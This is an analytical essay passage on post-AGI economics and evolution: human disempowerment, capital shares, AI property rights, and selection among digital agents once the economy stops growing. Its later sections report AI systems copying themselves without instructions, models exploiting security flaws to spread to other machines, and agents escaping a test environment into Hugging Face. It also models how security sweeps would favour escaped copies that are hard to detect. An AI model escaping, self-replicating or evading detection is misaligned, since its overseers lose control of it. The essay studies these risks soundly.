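Bonds and quotas work only if governments still want to protect humans. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that this motive could fade without any AI revolt. Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even harsh rulers some reason to keep people healthy and educated. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used AI for its police and army would have less reason to listen to its citizens. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar argument and adds that AI that replaces labour would entrench those who already hold power.

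Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, humans stay wealthy through capital or public payments but make fewer and fewer of the economy's decisions. In the absolute case, AI outbids them for land and energy, or suppliers stop making things that only humans need. Relative disempowerment turns into absolute more easily once growth stops, because a growing total no longer offsets humans' shrinking share.

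Human owners of fixed resources would have less bargaining power with a government than workers used to have, even if they paid more tax. A state needs workers' cooperation to collect income tax, because they can stop working, but it can collect rent from an energy site whether or not the owner cooperates.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a writer whose best case is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". Norway gets a large income from oil and shares it widely. However, it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to run the country.

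Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that human owners would lose ground even if governments left their property alone. One reason is that owners miss gains they can't foresee. An industrialist who rented a field knew what a factory there would earn, while the landlord knew only what the field had earned as a farm, so the landlord charged too little. Millidge calculates that if even 1% of value goes to newcomers in each round of investment, the original owners' share keeps shrinking. If that 1% comes out of the whole stock of capital, their share halves in 69 rounds.

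The result is different if newcomers take only a fraction of new wealth and the old owners keep what they already had. If the economy grows by a factor G and newcomers take a fraction k of each addition, the original owners' share at the end is

G^(−k)

of what it was at the start. After millionfold growth, a leak of 1% leaves them with 87% of their original share, a leak of 10% with 25%, and a leak of 50% with 0.1%. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value, so the last figure may be the most realistic. But this loss comes from growth and has nothing to do with how many copies there are. It stops at saturation.

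The end of growth might even help landlords. Millidge says that feudal landowners captured nearly all their tenants' surplus because harvests were predictable and everyone needed land. After saturation, the output of an energy site could become predictable again, so owners would know what to charge.

His point about managers would still apply. Shareholders often can't tell what a company's managers are doing, and AI managers could be faster and harder to understand than human ones. Anything they secretly kept would reduce the human share, just as selling assets does, and one AI manager could take as much as a million copies could.

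Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel reopened the argument in December 2025 with *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which predicts that patient owners of capital will eventually own almost everything if their property is secure. *Dos Capital* disputes that it will be secure. It collects several sceptical replies, including one from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against superintelligent AI to waving a handwritten ownership claim at the sea. In February 2026, Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* made a broader criticism, that economists often assume AI will change some quantities in the economy but leave its structure alone.

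Trammell doesn't think democracy must collapse once human labour is useless. People can have power because they are able to destroy things as well as because they are needed to make them, and he thinks a society could deliberately keep some of that power spread among many people. He compares this to people going to the gym after physical work disappeared. *Dos Capital* endorses Kulveit's reply that the human share of the capacity for violence would also fall towards zero. If so, people without capital would depend on charity. The essay adds that in such a rich world a very small tax could support everyone, so cost would be a poor reason to let them starve.

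### AI as a legal owner

For now, the law in at least some places prevents copies from owning property. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a computer program could not be the author of a picture under copyright law. The judges reasoned partly that copyright is a form of property, and that something unable to own property cannot be an author. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. An AI system may manage a company's money, but the money belongs to the company, which belongs to its shareholders.

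This puts today's agents in the first of Korinek's exceptions, where machines have no property rights and humans keep the rent. To make humans safer, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib proposed giving AI systems economic rights, so that they would gain more from trade than from conflict. In an online discussion of the proposal, *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether humans keep an advantage in producing some goods. That answer is not very reassuring if AI eventually does every job more cheaply than humans.

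Legal rights alone wouldn't transfer property, though, because agents on subsistence wages have nothing to save. Such rights would let successful lineages keep their profits, which now go to whoever owns the software, and would give digital agents standing to ask for benefits and votes.

Patel, in *Give AIs a stake in the future*, accepts these risks because he thinks human ownership can't survive otherwise. If AI outcompetes people at everything, human shareholdings and public payments have value only as long as AI systems follow the law. He thinks AI systems will follow it if that is in their interest.

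### Seizure at digital speed

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, explains why human property might be safe even if AI systems outnumber people. If some AI systems seized it, the others would fear being next, and many would stop working and investing. He compares this to Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth outside federal property. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution to take that wealth, and Alaska couldn't win a war against them. He thinks they leave it alone mainly because nobody would feel their property was secure afterwards. The argument doesn't require AI to like humans or need their labour.

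This argument is stronger in a growing economy, where theft scares investors, who then stop building, and everyone becomes poorer. After saturation there is less building to interrupt. Stolen land would go on producing energy as long as somebody maintained the equipment. Other owners would still fear being next, but the thieves would have less future growth to lose.

Assadi says his argument fails in three situations. A single dominant AI would have nobody to fear. AI systems that coordinated far better than humans could protect one another's property and take everyone else's. AI systems could also agree to respect only property owned by AIs. He considers the first unlikely, giving a 5 to 10% chance to an explosion in software ability. On the second, he notes that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet doesn't rob him. He admits that British settlers in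 Tasmania destroyed a much less technologically advanced society. But they met it suddenly and shared no laws with it, whereas he expects AI to develop gradually inside human institutions.

Assadi's historical examples are more reassuring about total seizure than about partial seizure, which he also discussed in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He points out that the Mongols and the British in India took a great deal from the people they conquered, but not everything. He also describes Thomas Jefferson's plan to get Native Americans to adopt more efficient farming, after which they would need less land and the government could take most of the rest. Digital owners might likewise leave humans enough to live comfortably and take whatever they thought humans used inefficiently.

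Even rare seizures of property become a problem if they happen on digital timescales. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their usual frequency but ran on those timescales, no human could expect to live through them all. Suppose property upheavals come once a century on average. A person then has about a 45% chance of living 80 years without one. If agents ran at 1,000 times human speed and had upheavals at the same rate per subjective year, there would be an average of ten every calendar year. To give a human a 90% chance of 80 years without an upheaval, their society could average only one in about 760,000 subjective years.

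Upheavals might not speed up that much, since armies and power stations still take time to build. Cyberattacks are less limited by build time, and they make conquest more profitable. Bostrom and Shulman point out that killing a country's workers destroys its production, but an attacker who replaces its digital workers and leaves the hardware intact takes over that production.

Hanson argues that groups rarely revolt against a society they belong to. He compares emulations to a younger generation, which could refuse to repay its student loans or pay for its parents' pensions but generally doesn't. Part of the reason is that the young expect to grow old themselves. Digital agents could have a similar reason to respect idle owners if they expected to become obsolete and live on savings. Agents that didn't mind deletion, or owned nothing, would lack that reason.

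Belonging to the same economy hasn't always protected rich minorities. *Dos Capital* argues that groups with a lot of wealth but little power have often lost their wealth while other people's property stayed secure. In 1972, for example, Idi Amin's government expelled most of Uganda's Asian minority, who owned much of the country's commerce, and handed out their businesses. The economy suffered badly, but the people who received the businesses still gained.

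Bostrom and Shulman think that copies built to enforce the law could make institutions much more stable. Until such institutions exist, human owners are probably safer among many rival lineages than alongside a single very large one. A lineage with 5% of the votes has to worry that it will be taxed or robbed after the humans, but one with 60% does not.

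## Does selection continue when a population stops growing?

A lineage with 5% of the votes has reason to behave well, but it may not stay at 5%. Whether it could reach 60% after total resources stop growing depends on selection. Selection can continue without growth because one type of agent can replace another while the total number of agents stays the same.

### How shares move inside a fixed total

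Biologists describe this process with the replicator equation. Let s be a type's share of the population, f its fitness (here, the rate at which its numbers grow) and F the average fitness of the whole population. Then

rate of change of s = s × (f − F)

When a population stops growing, its overall growth rate F is zero because some types lose as many members as others gain. Individual types can still have a nonzero fitness f, so their shares keep changing as long as they differ in fitness.

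Suppose a saturated economy has room for a million digital agents, and owners reassign every machine once a week. One type starts with 1,000 members and wins 1% more places per member than the others do. After a week it has about 1,010 members, and the other types together have lost 10 of their 999,000. The total stays at a million, but each week multiplies the ratio of this type to the rest by 1.01. After about 1,400 weeks, or 27 years, the type has gone from one in 1,000 agents to outnumbering the rest 1,000 to 1. It spends the first nine years below 10%, climbs from 10% to 90% in the next eight and a half, and replaces nearly all the remaining agents in the last nine.

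The calendar time depends on how often places change hands.

| Time between generations | Time to go from 1 in 1,000 to 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|
| One day | 3.8 years |
| One week | 27 years |
| Five years | about 6,900 years |
| 28 years, roughly a human generation | about 39,000 years |

Once the population stops growing, a new copy can start only when another agent gives up its place, so fast copying alone doesn't make selection fast. If agents were like Hanson's "spurs", which last one working day, a new generation would start every day. If they had secure five-year leases, selection would be nearly two thousand times slower.

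Even an advantageous type can die out by chance while it is rare. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* runs its simulations with the Moran process, a standard model in which one individual dies at each step and a newborn takes its place. Fitter individuals are more likely to be the parent. In such a population, a single agent with a 1% advantage has only about a 1% chance of founding a lineage that takes over, because its lineage usually dies out early. If there are a thousand such agents, their type has a better than 99.9% chance of taking over. A lineage that can pay for a thousand copies at once therefore avoids most of this risk.

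The biologist Kokko (2021) explains in *The stagnation paradox* why people find selection without growth confusing. If selection improves fitness, and fitness means growth, then populations should multiply faster and faster as they evolve. Yet nobody thinks that sharks and ginkgoes multiplied especially slowly in the Triassic. In her example, a million individuals of an ancestral type compete with a million of an evolved type that is 70% fitter. All three outcomes in the table are consistent with that 70% advantage.

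| Outcome | Ancestral type | Evolved type | Total | Evolved type's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both grow | 2,000,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,400,000 | 63% |
| Only the evolved type grows | 1,000,000 | 1,700,000 | 2,700,000 | 63% |
| The total cannot grow | 740,740 | 1,259,260 | 2,000,000 | 63% |

In the last case, the ancestral type could probably maintain its numbers until the evolved type appeared. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher called this loss "environmental deterioration", because competitors are part of an organism's environment and better competitors make that environment worse. Once the ancestral type has died out, each evolved individual only replaces itself, so an observer who arrived then would see no sign of the 70% advantage.

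Steady totals in a saturated economy would therefore not be evidence that selection had ended. Population, output and average returns could stay flat for centuries while one lineage replaced another. But selection displaces only those who have to compete to keep their places. Humans who own their land, replace themselves and sell nothing have a growth rate of zero, the same as the average, so their share stays constant.

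### Bacteria on a fixed ration

The longest laboratory test of selection on a fixed food supply began in 1988, when the microbiologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into a flask with a small, fixed amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and stop when the glucose runs out. The bacteria never exchange genes, so all their variation comes from random mutation (Lenski 2017, *What is adaptation by natural selection?*).

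In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) asked whether the bacteria would eventually run out of ways to improve. They mixed bacteria from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 with a reference strain that forms colonies of a different colour, let the two compete for three days, and counted the colonies of each. More than 1,100 of these contests showed that average fitness had risen in all nine populations they could test. The gain over 20,000 generations was about 5%, compared with predictions of 1.3% from a model in which fitness approaches a ceiling and 3.9% from a model without one.

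The model without a ceiling still has improvement slowing down. Its formula is

w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.095

where w is fitness relative to the original strain and t is the number of generations. Fitness reaches 1.72 after 60,000 generations, but only about 2.25 after a million. Small improvements can still transform a population, however. A strain that grows 5% faster than its neighbours gains about 26% on them during each day of hundredfold growth. It could go from one in 1,000 to outnumbering them 1,000 to 1 in about two months.

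The winning bacteria didn't increase the total population. Kokko points out that these evolved strains produced fewer, larger cells than their ancestor when each grew alone. In Hansson and Stuart's economic model, the type that sustains the largest population survives, but the bacteria are a reason not to assume that competition always works that way.

Lenski's flasks differ from a saturated economy in one important respect. Each morning the bacteria find plenty of food and little competition, so the experiment rewards whoever multiplies fastest in a daily boom. A chemostat is a closer match. In this device, a pump constantly adds fresh nutrients to a vessel and removes an equal volume of the mixture, including some of the cells. A type survives only if it grows as fast as the pump removes it. Under the usual model of bacterial growth, the lowest nutrient level at which a type can do this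 is

R* = K × D / (m − D)

where D is the fraction of the vessel that the pump replaces each hour, m is the type's maximum hourly growth rate, and K is the nutrient level at which it grows at half that rate. The type with the lowest R* wins, because it keeps eating until too little is left for the others to replace themselves.

Suppose a fast type has m = 1 and K = 10, while a frugal type has m = 0.6 and K = 2. If the pump replaces 20% of the vessel's contents each hour, the fast type needs a nutrient level of 2.5 and the frugal type needs only 1, so the frugal type takes over. At 55% an hour, the fast type needs about 12 and the frugal type 22, so the fast type wins. Hansen and Hubbell (1980), in *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition*, tested this theory with bacteria and found that measurements of each strain growing alone correctly predicted which would win when they grew together.

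The end of growth could change who wins in a digital economy in the same way. The advantage goes to whoever fills empty machines first while they are plentiful, but shifts to whoever can keep running on the least income once they are full. A lineage that led during growth might then lose to one that needs less income. A human who had to buy energy in that market would do badly, because a body can't be made to run on less and less.

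The bacterial experiments show that selection can continue for tens of thousands of generations on a fixed supply of glucose. They provide little evidence about economies with landlords, because no strain owned the glucose. If one strain controlled the pump and charged the others for access, R* would no longer determine which strains survived.

### Families and inheritance

Some evidence comes from human populations in which people do own the resources. *Survival of the Richest* (Clark and Hamilton, 2006) uses English wills from 1585 to 1638 to compare men's wealth with the number of children they left. The richest left about twice as many as the poorest. The economy was nearly static, so there weren't enough high positions for all the children of the rich, and many moved down the social scale. Descendants of the rich gradually replaced those of the poor in humbler occupations.

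If a type of family kept a twofold advantage, it would go from one in 1,000 to outnumbering everyone else 1,000 to 1 in just 20 generations. Real families don't keep their advantages that long. When Clark later argued that this process had helped cause the Industrial Revolution, the economist Deirdre McCloskey objected that the children of exceptional parents tend to be closer to average. If each generation passes on half of its advantage, only 3% is left after five generations. Wills are also an imperfect record, since the poorest people rarely made one.

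The link between wealth and family size has weakened or reversed in many modern societies, but people from large families still tend to have somewhat more children themselves. Population forecasts often assume that birth rates in rich countries will settle at a low level. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (Collins and Page, 2019) instead treats family size as partly inherited. In its model, birth rates rise again because children from large families make up a growing share of each generation.

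Inheritance has to be fairly strong for this to happen. Suppose 1% of people belong to a group whose couples have three children on average, while other couples have 1.5. If every child follows their parents' example, the group doubles relative to everyone else in each generation and becomes the majority in about seven. If half of its children adopt the smaller family size, its share doesn't grow. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) likewise found that low birth rates could persist if new ways of life kept appearing quickly enough.

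The same reasoning applies to keeping property, where selection could protect the human share. Suppose a tenth of human-owned land belongs to families that never sell, and the other families sell 1% of their remaining land each year to digital buyers. After 500 years, humans have lost almost 90% of their land. The decline then nearly stops, because almost all the remaining land belongs to the families that don't sell. But this works only if their heirs also refuse to sell for centuries, and each generation of human heirs is free to decide otherwise.

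### Exact copies and locked-in values

A digital agent's copies start with all of its convictions, so a successful type needn't lose half of its descendants to another way of life. Selection among existing types could therefore be unusually efficient. But such accurate copying might eventually end selection by preventing new types from appearing.

Selection needs differences to work on. *Cancer Evolvability Determines Therapy Outcomes*, a modelling study of how tumours become resistant to drugs, uses the rule

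rate of change of a trait = heritable variation × selection pressure

as the cancer study sets it out. If heritable variation is zero, the trait stays the same however severe the competition. The study also treats the size of a population and its traits separately. Both must stop changing before the model counts the population as stable, so zero growth alone isn't enough.

Tierra, a program that the biologist Thomas Ray wrote around 1990, shows how much evolution depends on copying errors. Small programs in it copy themselves and compete for a fixed amount of memory and processing time. When memory fills up, Tierra deletes some of them, mostly the oldest. Ray started with a program 80 instructions long, and parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared that used their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry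 (2026) adds that such systems also produce deception, arms races and parasites of parasites, all without anyone choosing the winners. But Ray had programmed random errors into Tierra. Without them, his first program would have filled the memory with copies of itself, and no new kinds of program would have appeared.

Engineers could make errors in an agent's stored values extremely rare. Suppose a description of those values takes up a gigabyte, or eight billion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping on any day. A single copy would pick up about eight errors a day. If the agent keeps three copies and corrects them every day by majority vote, an error survives only when the same bit flips in two copies on the same day, which would happen about once in 114,000 years. With five copies, the average wait is about 34 trillion years. These figures assume that errors are independent,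 so they don't apply to an attacker who changes all five copies at once.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses this kind of error correction to argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. Such an institution could store the minds it trusted and consult fresh copies of them in any dispute about what its founders meant.

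Exact copying alone wouldn't preserve the balance of power between lineages, however. If a thousand lineages copy themselves perfectly and one has a 1% advantage, it keeps gaining until the others are gone, and selection then ends. The original balance would last only if all the lineages were equally fit or if common rules stopped the fitter ones from expanding. Christiano expects equal fitness when patient agents with different goals follow the same strategy.

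Error correction protects only what an agent stores. Copies may still come to want different things as they learn different jobs, as Hanson argued about superorganisms.

Redesign is a larger source of variation. A lineage that never changes its software preserves its values but falls behind lineages that improve theirs. One that builds better successors has to check that they still share its goals. Suppose these checks take 2% of its budget, and a less careful rival spends that money on extra copies instead. If this gives the rival a 2% advantage per generation, it can go from one agent for every 1,000 in the careful lineage to 1,000 for every one in about 700 generations. The rival's successors may not share its original goals, but they will still hold the machines. Competition might therefore favour fairly faithful copying over perfect copying, at least while useful new designs remain to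 be found.

Design improvements may become scarce after a long period of saturation, which would make staying faithful less of a disadvantage. But they may not stop completely, since Lenski's bacteria were still improving after 60,000 generations in an environment far simpler than an economy.

Lock-in could also help humans, because the technology that preserves a lineage's ambitions for a million years could equally preserve property laws, or a family trust that never sells its land.

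### Selection by owners and customers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution would shape AI even though people now decide which systems to copy. He applied the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some leave more descendants than others, and descendants inherit the traits responsible. AI systems differ, companies build new models from successful old ones, and unsuccessful ones disappear. Hendrycks concluded that competing companies and governments would adopt whichever agents beat their rivals, and that these agents would tend to deceive and seek power.

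In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but reject this conclusion. Dogs meet the conditions too, and centuries of selection have made most of them gentle because breeders didn't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Biologists call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes and regains control of its own reproduction. By this standard, AI is domesticated, since developers decide which systems to train, release and retire. Selection reliably produces selfishness only when no intelligent agent is choosing which variants reproduce.

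Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI can be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI that is good at killing. But they doubt that market competition must make AI dangerous. They note that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and even its designers don't fully understand how it works.

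They also point out that technology doesn't pass down neat family lines, because companies copy ideas from their competitors and engineers redesign products from scratch. If a cheaper way to run an agent spreads to every lineage within a month, no lineage gets far ahead of the others. Selection then acts mostly on techniques, and the agents' owners, including human ones, can keep roughly the shares of wealth they had.

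In *Evolvable AI*, two biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the tests and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which nobody does. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they worry that the first could turn into the second. They found the comparison with domestic animals too comforting. Selecting cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping, but selecting AI for intelligence could help it deceive its developers or escape.

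Boudry replied that chess programs have become vastly better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That is a fair point about ability in general, but a chess program's skill is useful only for chess. An agent that can write software, manage accounts and find security flaws has the skills it would need to run copies of itself without permission. Boudry's stronger argument is that having these skills doesn't automatically give an agent a reason to use them that way.

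They also disagree about what happens when thousands of people select. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than farming, because some users will select for addictive content or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry compares these models to medieval crops and dog breeds, which many independent breeders developed in different directions. He is probably right that such variety makes all AI less likely to converge on a single dangerous type. But it also supplies the heritable differences that selection needs, and one fast-spreading type can be enough to displace others.

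### Which systems get more copies now

In 2026, the evidence still fits the breeder scenario better. The commentator bturtel observes in *Darwin's LLMs* that developers choose models by size, speed, ability and test scores. Those choices and customer demand determine how many copies of a model run. A popular model gets more hardware, but its developer eventually replaces it with a newer one, however well it once sold.

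Humans have mostly set the selection criteria, even for software that rewrites itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model modify it, and tests the result. Boudry notes that an agent's chance of producing offspring depends largely on how it does on two sets of programming problems that people wrote.

Some evidence also suggests that AI can copy itself without a breeder. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller et al., 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and a 2026 experiment in which language models exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other machines. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A reader of Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* (2026) called this a form of self-preservation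 and replication, and argued that the line between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed.

That goes too far, because a single successful escape isn't enough for selection. The escaped agents would have to stay running, pass on the traits that helped them escape, and outnumber agents without those traits over many generations. Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in AI development acts on parameters and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". Still, the experiments show that the technical obstacles to feral AI are shrinking. Boudry thinks some AI will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose.

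If that happened, attempts to remove it could make the survivors harder to catch. Suppose one escaped copy in 10,000 is difficult to detect. Each security sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the elusive ones, and both types then multiply equally until the next sweep. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of elusive to ordinary copies by 50, so after three sweeps the elusive copies outnumber the ordinary ones by more than 12 to 1. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way, which is why Müller and colleagues want human control of AI reproduction to be complete. Boudry expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with neither side winning permanently.

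In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need measurable signs that an AI system has become able to evolve. They want assessments to cover the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities. Useful measurements might include how many copies run without an identifiable owner, how long those copies last, and whether their successors spread faster than they did.

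At saturation, every machine would already have a user, so a feral copy would have to take capacity from somebody. That would make the copy easier to notice in one way and give the machine's owner a strong reason to remove it. The end of growth would change less for domesticated agents. An owner with a fixed number of machines would still replace a poor agent with a better one, so selection would continue at whatever pace owners chose, and they would receive the extra income.
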